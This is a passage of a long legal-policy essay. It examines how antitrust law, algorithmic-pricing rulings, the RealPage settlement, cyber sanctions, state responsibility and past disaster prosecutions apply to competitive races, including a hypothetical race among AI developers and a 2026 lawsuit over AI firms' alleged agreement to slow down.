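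The Ninth Circuit left open whether its analysis would have changed if the program had shared one hotel's confidential data with the others, and what happens when a firm lets an outside company set binding prices. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*).

Three months later, the Third Circuit let a similar claim go ahead over the same software in Atlantic City. These guests alleged that the program combined the casino-hotels' confidential prices and occupancy figures and used them to recommend a price to each. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more. Casinos make most of their money from gambling and normally want their rooms full, so this was strange. A former executive of the software company had also advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The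 court said it could think of no explanation for the hotels' pricing except collusion.

That slightly overstates the difference, since the two petrol stations also keep their prices up without colluding in the legal sense. But the court only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue, and the guests must still prove them. The two courts also disagree less than they seem to. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that the Third Circuit was the first appeals court to rule directly on a hub-and-spoke claim about pricing software, because the Las Vegas guests had abandoned theirs. Both courts require an agreement, but the Third Circuit is readier to infer one if competitors knowingly pool their secrets.

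Evidence about how a pricing program handles data can decide a case. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California court ruled for the defendants because the software did not mix competitors' confidential data to suggest prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, by Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues. They are defence lawyers who have represented companies in several of these disputes.

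The federal antitrust agencies want a broader rule. As Arnold & Porter (2025) describe it, a software company can invite competitors to act together, and a competitor can accept by signing up, even if the competitors never deal with one another directly. This is close to Posner's idea of offer and acceptance, with a contract in place of the price rise. This argument is stronger than his because signing a contract is a deliberate act on a known date, but a hotel may sign simply because the software works well.

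### The RealPage settlement

In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data to set rents and included features that limited rent cuts. The two sides settled in November 2025, before any trial, so no court decided whether the landlords had an agreement. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by any party.

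According to the Justice Department, its deal with RealPage bars the company's software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and must remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will check that RealPage complies. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Several states are still pursuing their own claims, and *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss them.

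The settlement is a partial answer to Turner's question about what a court could order. RealPage had to change its software, which a monitor can inspect, and nobody told the landlords to ignore the rental market or charge a particular rent. But this was possible because one company supplied many competitors and was willing to settle. In a separate class action, tenants reached 26 settlements with the landlords totaling $141.8 million, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

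### Laws that ban the tool

Some states have tried to avoid having to prove an agreement by legislating against the software. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers every industry and defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, as Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* notes. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* overstates the ban by describing the law as outlawing the use of these algorithms. A separate provision forbids coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's price, even without a conspiracy. AB 325 also makes it easier to sue, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action.

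New York went much further for rented homes, in effect keeping the requirement of an agreement in name only. Under a law that took effect in December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" is treated as having entered an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord has made no actual agreement with anyone.

A federal judge blocked that provision on free-speech grounds on September 29, 2026. The judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. The provision did not distinguish between confidential and public data, so it would have barred a landlord from taking a consultant's advice based only on advertised rents (Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026)). The judge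 called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The state has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

| Rule | Is an agreement between competitors necessary? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Yes, and using the same software is not enough by itself | In force |
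| RealPage settlement | The court made no finding, and RealPage accepted limits on its software | Approved in May 2026 |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, except where one business coerces another into using the recommended price | In force |
| New York's rule for landlords | No, using the tool knowingly or recklessly is enough | The attorney general can't enforce it for now |
| New York's rule for software suppliers | Yes, it bans helping landlords to agree not to compete | In force |
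| Connecticut's rent law | No, it bans setting rents with the software, with an exception for public data | In force |
| New Jersey's FAIR Act | No, it bans landlords from paying for a service that coordinates rents using confidential data | Starts in July 2027 |

Connecticut and New Jersey therefore have the clearest bans on a shared tool, and both allow some use of public information. This probably makes the bans easier to defend in court, but also easier to avoid. The petrol stations, for example, need no confidential data because their prices are on roadside signs. New York's provision came closest to covering such a case, which is why the judge blocked it. Turner's worry about ordering a seller to ignore its rivals is now, in effect, a constitutional objection.

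These laws also offer little help with the AI race, because the five firms are not following recommendations from a common supplier and each can learn of a rival's launch from the news. A legislature would have to regulate what each firm does, or give a regulator power to change the market without finding that any firm broke the law.

### The lawsuit against slowing down

The law may apply more easily to companies that agree not to race. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

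According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say the companies coordinated mainly on September 12. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together and improve safety. Within hours, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

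The plaintiffs have an unusual advantage because they know whom to sue and can quote what each defendant wrote. But the Third Circuit describes an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and a court might see four public statements praising a proposal as opinions rather than commitments. A promise by one company to delay a particular model if the others did the same would be far better evidence.

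The subscribers also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers treat the statement as an early stage of the coordination. The signatories were asking governments to support a global slowdown, and American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together. But the statement could still hurt the defendants, because it is evidence of the same competitive pressure that makes it so hard to hold anyone liable for a race. If slowing down alone is against a company's interests, and all four slow down at once, a court has a reason to infer that they agreed.

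The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which would seem to include Anthropic's later training delay if the company decided on it independently. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much the alleged agreement harmed them, which means estimating how good the chatbots would have been without it.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, a safety motive may not protect the companies from liability. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, argues that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The U.S. Supreme Court took much the same view in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether that was true,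 because Congress had already chosen competition.

Section 1 has a perverse result in the five-firm example. If three firms agreed to test their systems fully, they would give up a total of 12 and spare the public a harm of 100. Section 1 doesn't apply to the race, because the firms can race without any agreement, but it may well apply to the agreement that would stop the race.

There are still good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting it. Roger Diamond's lawsuit over the same smog failed, but the government could bring its case because it alleged an agreement. The carmakers' alleged pact and the proposed AI slowdown have opposite effects on public safety, but in both, competitors would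 be deciding together how fast a technology should develop, so a judge might find it hard to write a rule that allowed only the slowdown.

### Should the companies get a waiver?

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and proposed in his essay that the government mediate the discussions, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

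Both could be right, because they may be describing different activities. Companies can usually share the results of safety tests or discuss how to secure their systems without restricting what any of them sells. Agreeing on how fast to train new models or when to release them is much riskier, because it limits competition directly. The phrase "safety conversations" could cover both kinds of activity, so a useful waiver would have to list what the companies may discuss and what they may decide.

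A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute the companies would not stop customers from suing, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. To be protected from those suits too, the companies would need a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence, but extending it to an AI slowdown would be contentious. A new law looked unlikely in September, when President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

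The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. This is a reason not to let the companies write the terms themselves, and his clients say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. A waiver with government supervision would address much of the concern. A waiver that only suspended antitrust law would let the leading companies protect their position against smaller rivals and present this as a safety measure.

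Even a well-drafted waiver would only permit an agreement. Each of the five firms would still gain 4 by breaking its promise and hurrying, and a firm that refused to sign could hurry openly. Congress would therefore also have to make the agreement enforceable. Alternatively, it could require the tests by law, and the firms would not need an agreement.

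## Sanctions and state responsibility, which need a named party

A government can impose sanctions without proving that there was an agreement, but it must name the party it is sanctioning. Once a finance ministry lists a company, the company's banks may freeze its accounts the same day. Cyber sanctions are a good example because they come closer than other existing sanctions to dealing with harm done through software.

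### From suspicion to a frozen account

Suppose a foreign gang locks an American hospital's computers and demands a ransom, and the gang rented its servers from a hosting company abroad. The US government can put the gang, the hosting company or both on its sanctions list.

The power to impose these sanctions comes from an order in which the White House (2015) declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, then decides whether a company meets the criteria, which the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) rewrote. The attack must be reasonably likely to threaten US security, foreign policy or the economy, or have contributed to such a threat. It must also either have the purpose of disrupting critical services or causing other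 listed damage, or simply "involve" such disruption or damage.

The hosting company meets the criteria if it materially supported the attack, whether or not it knew what its customer was doing. The government can then list the company's directors solely because they sit on the board. The order expressly requires knowledge only when someone profits from data, money or trade secrets that hackers have stolen.

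The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) gathers the evidence. ACSS (2017), an association of sanctions specialists, quotes OFAC as saying that it draws on American agencies, foreign governments, United Nations expert panels and press reports. Once OFAC names the company, anyone in the United States who holds the company's property must freeze it. A note to *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* explains that the freeze also covers any business in which the company has a stake of 50% or more, so OFAC has to name the owner but not the business.

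In the European Union, the ministers of the member states decide together whom to sanction. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) lets them list people who carried out a cyberattack, people who helped, even by failing to act, and people associated with either. The published list gives the reasons for each entry and, where available, details such as dates of birth and passport numbers. In May 2026 it contained 19 people and seven entities, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records nine more people and four more entities in July. The list is still short for a regime that began in 2019, perhaps because hackers hide their identities well.

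To sanction someone, a British minister needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the person has been involved in harmful cyber activity, according to the UK Government's *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* (2020). The activity counts if it undermines the country's security or prosperity "or is intended to", so intent is not required. Since April 2025, a minister has also been able to copy a listing by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada if this is in the public interest. The copied listing lapses after at most 112 days unless the minister can meet the ordinary test by then. Under either procedure, the minister must designate the person "by name".

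A listed company can ask to be removed. The EU must review a listing if the company submits observations, and it reviews the whole list at least once a year. In the United States, the company petitions OFAC, arguing that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed, and it can offer remedial steps. It can also request a list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Launches New Portal for Requesting Removal from a Sanctions List* (2026) reports that a new website explains the stages of review, but removal has long been slow and hard to obtain. OFAC says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to change behaviour, which makes sense for a hosting company that can stop renting servers to criminals.

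### Removing one firm from the race

The current cyber sanctions rules would not apply to the five AI firms that rush their releases. Customers install the products willingly, and the British regulations exclude anything the owner of a computer system has agreed to. The American criteria have covered only foreigners since the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), and most leading AI developers are American. The White House wanted to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents", according to A&O Shearman's *Trump White House Issues Executive Order on Cybersecurity*.

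A government could write new criteria and use them to shut down one of the five firms before any of them released its system. But the other four would still hurry, and three are enough to cause the harm, so the public would still lose 100.

The pressure to hurry might even increase. Together the five firms would have gained 20 from their customers. If those customers all move to the remaining four firms, each gains 5 by hurrying instead of 4. Removing a second firm doesn't help either, because three are left. Removing a third prevents the harm, but the remaining two then each gain 10 by hurrying. That would strongly attract newcomers, and if just one entered and hurried, the harm would return.

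Criminal markets also partly recover when they lose a supplier. In February 2024 police in several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that rented out ransomware, and three governments later sanctioned its leader. Many of the hackers who used its software moved to rival gangs. Ransom payments still fell that year, so removing a big supplier can disrupt a market for a while even when rivals take its customers.

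Threatening all five AI firms in advance would work better than removing one of them. If the government credibly promised to list any firm that skipped its tests, and a listing cost the firm more than 4, every firm would test. But this is a safety rule with a very severe penalty, and it works because it applies to every firm, so nobody has to identify a culprit. Fines would probably be more credible. If all five firms skipped their tests anyway, listing them would cut the government's own hospitals and banks off from their AI suppliers.

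Targeting one company works when nobody can take its place. If only three firms could build these systems, stopping any one of them would prevent the harm. Rusal, a Russian company, made about 6% of the world's aluminium when the US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2018. The price of aluminium rose by more than a quarter within two weeks, because other smelters couldn't quickly replace Rusal's output. Much of the cost fell on manufacturers that had done nothing wrong. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner, the oligarch Oleg Deripaska, gave up control.

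Restricting a scarce input is a more promising way to slow AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government can slow many developers at once by using export licences to limit where those machines go, and it doesn't have to accuse ASML of any wrongdoing.

Restraining the market leader can also slow the other firms if they hurry only because the leader does. The five-firm example has no such leader, so officials would need evidence of how competitors respond to one another before expecting a listing to slow the race.

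### When is a country responsible?

Now suppose the five firms are in five different countries, and each government lets its firm hurry because it fears falling behind. Another country suffers the harm and wants to hold the governments responsible.

The general rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as stating customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission explains that the state doesn't have to have intended any harm, unless the obligation requires intent, as the ban on genocide does. The state also can't defend itself by showing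 that its own law permitted the conduct.

The obstacle in the five-country race is attributing a company's conduct to a state. Ministries, parliaments, courts and armies are organs of the state, so what they do in that role is the state's conduct. A private company's conduct normally isn't, unless the state instructed, directed or controlled it. A government that only hopes its national AI firm will win has not directed the firm to skip its tests.

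Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, for instance because they ran a dangerous facility together. The injured state can bring a claim against any of them, but it can't recover more than it lost, and a state that pays can seek a contribution from the others. The rule resembles joint and several liability, but it doesn't settle whether one state must pay for everything. It also fits the race poorly, because five governments that each fail to restrain a different firm have committed five separate acts, if they have done anything wrong.

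The need for a prior wrong also limits what the injured country can do in response. A state may take a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act such as suspending a trade treaty, to make another state meet its obligations. But the other state must already have committed a wrongful act, and the response must be proportionate. No treaty requires countries to slow down AI development. If a country felt threatened by another's AI race and suspended a trade treaty with it, and the other had broken no obligation, only the first country would have broken the law. It could still refuse to sell the other country chips, unless an agreement obliged it to, because a lawful act needs no justification even if it is unfriendly.

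### A duty to try

The main way around the attribution problem is to hold a state responsible for its own failure to control private companies. States have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to make a proper effort to prevent harm but not to guarantee success. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change, which almost every country contributes to and none causes alone.

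Some governments had told the Court that they could not be responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court replied that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate those emissions if it did not take the measures within its power, so nobody needs to attribute the emissions themselves to the state. The duty remains even though the harm has many sources.

The Court said due diligence requires a government to pass suitable rules, monitor compliance and enforce them. The government must also look for scientific evidence of the danger, use readily available technology to reduce it and assess the effects of especially significant projects. Sometimes it must notify and consult other countries. Rich and technically advanced countries must do more, and scientific uncertainty does not justify delay.

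The opinion also separates responsibility from causation more clearly than any national rule on damages does. A state that breaches its duty is responsible whether or not the breach caused any harm. Causation matters only when another state seeks reparation, which requires it to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss. The Court rejected the arguments that such a nexus is impossible to show for climate change and that courts should presume it. In the five-country race, each government could therefore be in breach for not regulating its firm, even though its restraint alone would have changed nothing. The injured country would face the familiar difficulty of proving causation only if it sought compensation.

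The Court held that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so any state, injured or not, can demand that another stop breaching them. Only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. The Court also recognised that uncoordinated national efforts may achieve little, so states must cooperate in good faith, though they don't have to conclude a treaty.

The opinion is not binding, as IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* notes. The UN General Assembly endorsed it on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those against, so some of the countries with the most to lose from the duty opposed the endorsement. An injured country also could not simply sue the United States or China,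 the two leading AI powers, because neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

The Court was applying an established duty to protect the environment, so extending its reasoning to AI would be a further step. The analogy is quite strong for a disaster that crosses borders, such as an AI agent disabling another country's hospitals after the agent's home government ignored warnings. It is weaker for an unplanned loss of control, because nobody can measure human influence over an economy the way scientists measure emissions. The loss might also fall mainly on a government's own citizens, who would have to rely on human rights law rather than a claim by another state.

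A government can assess risks, inspect its companies and consult its neighbours without measuring its exact share of a future harm. If states accepted a duty to do these things for AI, a government that had never examined what its companies were building would be easy to find in breach, whatever other governments had done.

### Sanctioning plotters who may not exist

A frightened government might still prefer to blame a few powerful people for an unplanned loss of control and sanction them. No government seems to have tried this, so the consequences can only be inferred from how sanctions and races work.

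The executives' replacements would face the same competitors and investors, so they would have the same reasons to hurry. A sanctioned hosting company can get off the sanctions list by dropping its criminal customers, but an AI company can't end a race by itself. If it slowed down, it would lose business to its rivals and the danger would remain, so officials might see no reason to remove it from the list.

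Sanctions would also antagonize people whose help the government needs. The companies know the most about how their systems fail, and their leaders would have to carry out any slowdown. If the government listed a foreign developer, American safety researchers might need a licence to work with it, and the developer would have good reason to hide its test results from the government. If the developer were Chinese, Beijing might well treat the listing as an attempt to win the race, and become less willing to negotiate limits on both countries.

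These risks are much easier to justify when there is evidence that a particular party did wrong. A foreign company that knowingly builds its products from a rival's stolen trade secrets may already meet the American criteria for sanctions. Officials should be able to say what the company did and what it would have to stop doing to be removed from the list. If they can show only that it competed, they have probably listed the wrong party.

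## What prosecutions after large system failures achieved

Investigators of real disasters have had the same trouble telling wrongdoers from ordinary competitors. They can blame one person for what a whole system did, or excuse wrongdoing because the system failed. Four cases from the past two decades show both errors.

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Financial crisis, 2008 | Grenfell Tower fire, 2017 | Uber test-car crash, 2018 |
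|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was examined | Traders across the market | Banks, lenders and rating agencies | More than 15,000 people and 700 organisations | The safety driver, Uber and Arizona's regulators |
| Who was charged | One trader | Very few people, and no senior executive successfully | Nobody by early December 2026 | The safety driver |
| How long it took | Five years to an arrest, almost ten to a sentence | The time limit for most charges was five years | Nine years until police sent full files to prosecutors | Two years to a charge, five to a guilty plea |
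| Findings on cause | A huge sale in a nervous market | Widespread fraud, but its share in causing the crisis is disputed | Cladding was the main reason the fire spread | An inattentive driver and poor safety management |
| Main repair | Automatic trading halts | Stricter rules for banks | A ban on combustible cladding on new tall buildings | A second employee in the car and automatic braking |

### The flash crash and the London trader

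By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But trading can be heavy even when buyers are scarce. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. A program that followed volume would therefore have sold about eight times as fast while prices collapsed.

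By 2:45 p.m. less than 1% of the morning's orders to buy these contracts remained. The Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, dropped from about $40 to one cent within three minutes and recovered a minute later.

In less than five months, the staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published an explanation that attributed the crash to the large sale, the unsettled market and the reactions of other trading programs. CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues, who could see which account had made each trade, concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last contracts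 at each price before slower traders could, and none of the trading they or the regulators' staff described was a crime.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader, at the request of the US Justice Department. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, for example to make other traders think there are more sellers than there are. The 22 charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. According to HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015), the CFTC's head of enforcement said Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was "one of the conditions that led to the flash crash". That claim was fairly careful, but Sarao became known as the trader blamed for the crash.

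Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the claim using every order in the market for these contracts, recorded to the millisecond. They found a heavy imbalance consistent with spoofing, but the extra sell orders were priced well away from the current price and were unlikely to be accepted. On the days they studied, such distant orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation was enough. Even if his orders had triggered the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

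The finding isn't conclusive, because researchers can't rerun the day without Sarao or inspect the trading programs' code. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some of those programs may have watched distant orders and withdrawn from the market in response. But if such a small trader could bring down the whole market, the market's fragility would be the bigger problem.

In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, and that he faced more than $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban. A prosecutor can prove spoofing without proving that it caused a crash, and because Sarao pleaded guilty, no trial court tested whether his spoofing had caused this one. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top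 of the four months he had spent in a London jail. The government had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's cooperation was probably the most useful result of the case. He showed investigators how to recognise spoofing, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people, some from high-frequency trading firms. These prosecutions make markets more honest, but they don't stop a large, lawful sale from setting off another crash.

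### Repairs that did not wait for a culprit

American exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a steep fall, since 1988. They were not triggered on May 6, 2010, because the market fell by 9% and the lowest trigger was 10%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m., and the crash came at about 2:45.

The SEC approved trial halts for individual shares in June 2010, a month after the flash crash. In May 2012 it added a mechanism that blocks trades in a share when its price moves too far too fast, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. It also lowered the triggers for market-wide halts to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. A 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. now stops trading for 15 minutes, so the new rule would have halted the market during the flash crash.

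Exchanges first used the new triggers in March 2020, when falling prices halted the market on four days. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 shares and other securities. The SEC (2022) concluded that the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market, but it called the evidence that they calm prices "not conclusive". In the first halt, in October 1997, the market reopened after 30 minutes and then fell until it reached the next trigger, which is a reason to doubt that halts calm prices.

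Whatever their effect on prices, the halts apply to every trader and require no finding of fault, so the SEC could introduce them years before anyone had settled who was right about Sarao.

### Bankers after two crises

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and sold most of them with the highest credit rating. When borrowers defaulted, the losses spread through the financial system. Hardly anyone went to prison, whereas prosecutors had convicted a great many people after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed.

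Counts of those earlier cases differ. Rakoff (2014), in *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?*, counts more than 800 successful prosecutions, and PBS's *Were Bankers Jailed in Past Financial Crises?* counts more than 1,000 convicted bankers. Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, says that more than 1,700 people went to prison, compared with one person convicted of defrauding a bank in the 2008 crisis. Prosecutors also convicted senior people. A U.S. Department of Justice table of fraud cases at financial institutions lists 1,608 convictions of chief executives, directors and other high-ranking officers, and only 51 acquittals.

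Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, takes no position on whether any particular executive committed fraud in the years before 2008. If none did, he writes, prosecuting them would be "scapegoating". But the official inquiry had found signs of fraud throughout the mortgage market, and he thinks the Justice Department gave poor reasons for not charging senior people.

One of those reasons was a version of the many-hands problem. Intent was hard to prove because top executives were several levels above the staff who put the securities together, and the mortgages often came from other companies. Rakoff answers that prosecutors could have argued wilful blindness. The banks' own reports to the government of suspected mortgage fraud rose 20-fold between 1998 and 2005, then doubled in the next four years. An executive who never asked why the securities kept their top rating may have been deliberately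 avoiding the answer.

Officials also argued that sophisticated buyers might not have relied on what the banks told them, but in a criminal fraud case American prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie. Officials worried too that charging a large bank could damage the economy. Rakoff points out that this is no reason to spare the bank's executives, since nobody thinks a bank would collapse because one of them went on trial.

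Rakoff admits that his own explanations are speculative. The FBI had moved many of its fraud investigators to counter-terrorism after 2001. By about 2007 it had 120 agents to review more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud, or over 400 each. The government had also encouraged risky lending, so executives could claim they had done what it wanted. Above all, prosecutors had come to prefer settlements with companies. To convict a senior executive, they would normally start with a junior employee, offer a lighter sentence in return for evidence and work upwards. Prosecutors skip this process when they settle. The company's own lawyers investigate, and the company pays a fine and promises to improve.

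The corporate lawyer Marty Robins replied in The New York Review of Books that terrible management is not a crime, and that much of the reckless conduct concerned risks the banks had disclosed. He pointed out that a jury had acquitted two managers of a Bear Stearns hedge fund. Rakoff answered that one acquittal is weak evidence about other cases. He cited the former head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, who agreed to pay $67.5 million to settle a civil fraud case without admitting the allegations, and wondered why no criminal case had followed.

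Robins's distinction between recklessness and fraud is correct, but later research makes it hard to argue that the banks were only reckless. Researchers compared what banks told investors about each loan with independent records, such as other debts on the same house, and found at least one of three kinds of false information in 48.8% of the loans. The banks had also paid outside firms to check loans before selling them, then sold many that failed. In settlements with the Justice Department, 11 banks confirmed that staff widely knew of such problems. Griffin has a financial interest in this conclusion because he owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud and another that is suing banks over it, but the evidence from the settlements doesn't depend on his judgement.

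Competition played a large part too. The lenders that committed the most fraud gained market share fastest until 2006, and rating agencies relaxed their ratings to match their rivals'. One senior banker told the official inquiry that his bank had decided to "hold our nose" and buy the loans to stay in business. This resembles the race between the five AI firms, except that many of the banks also lied, and competition does not excuse lying.

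This shows that prosecutors had good reason to find out who had read the failed checks, though it doesn't prove that a particular chief executive was guilty. They mostly didn't find out, and part of the problem was timing. Most of the evidence emerged three to ten years after the crisis, Griffin says in Brooks, *Fraud Revealed as Key to Financial Crash*, and by then time limits had often expired. He recommends longer limits for some financial crimes, and prison as well as fines. The banks have paid at least $137 billion in settlements, but Griffin found no systematic evidence that the employees involved suffered in their careers.

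It is harder to say how much of the crisis the fraud caused. House prices fell by 32.5% in postcodes with a lot of misreported lending and by 5.4% in those with little. But dishonest lenders may have been drawn to places where prices were already likely to crash, and Griffin accepts that most of the studies can't firmly establish causes.

Legislators and regulators made most of the repairs, requiring banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money so that they could absorb larger losses. It is doubtful that more prosecutions would have prevented much. The savings-and-loan convictions were about as thorough as such a campaign gets, and mortgage fraud was widespread again within two decades.

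### Fifteen thousand people and one tower

British police investigated the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London where 72 people died on 14 June 2017. They examined the role of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations, according to Reuters, and gathered 165 million electronic files. On 30 September 2026 they finished sending prosecutors their files on 54 people and 20 organisations.

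The possible offences in the Grenfell Tower case include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges* reports that 220 investigators have worked on the case and that police are having replicas of parts of the tower built for £2 million in case of a trial.

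The Grenfell Tower inquiry's final report, in 2024, found "decades of failure" by governments and the building industry to act on the danger of flammable materials. It also found that companies which made and sold the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest and had engaged in "deliberate and sustained" manipulation of fire tests. This dishonesty affects how much blame other people deserve, since an architect who chose a panel because of a false test result has a much better excuse than one who never checked.

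The Grenfell inquiry had established by October 2019 that the cladding was the principal reason the fire spread so fast, but a manslaughter prosecutor must still connect the deaths to a particular defendant's gross negligence or to the way a particular organisation was managed. The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* notes that the housing ministry is immune from prosecution, although the local council is not.

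The government banned combustible cladding on new residential buildings over 18 metres in 2018, the year after the Grenfell Tower fire. The ban did not remove the cladding from existing towers, but it was in place about eight years before prosecutors had the full files. Grenfell United, a group of survivors and bereaved families, does not regard such changes as a substitute for trials. It wants those whose crimes cost lives to go to prison, and says people will see real consequences only when that happens.

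Nine years is a long wait, and memories fade. But the police searched thoroughly, looking far beyond the people closest to the fire, and did not treat everyone involved as equally guilty. This reduces the risk of blaming too few people or too many.

### The moral crumple zone

The investigation of the Uber crash was much smaller. In March 2019, about a year after the crash, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

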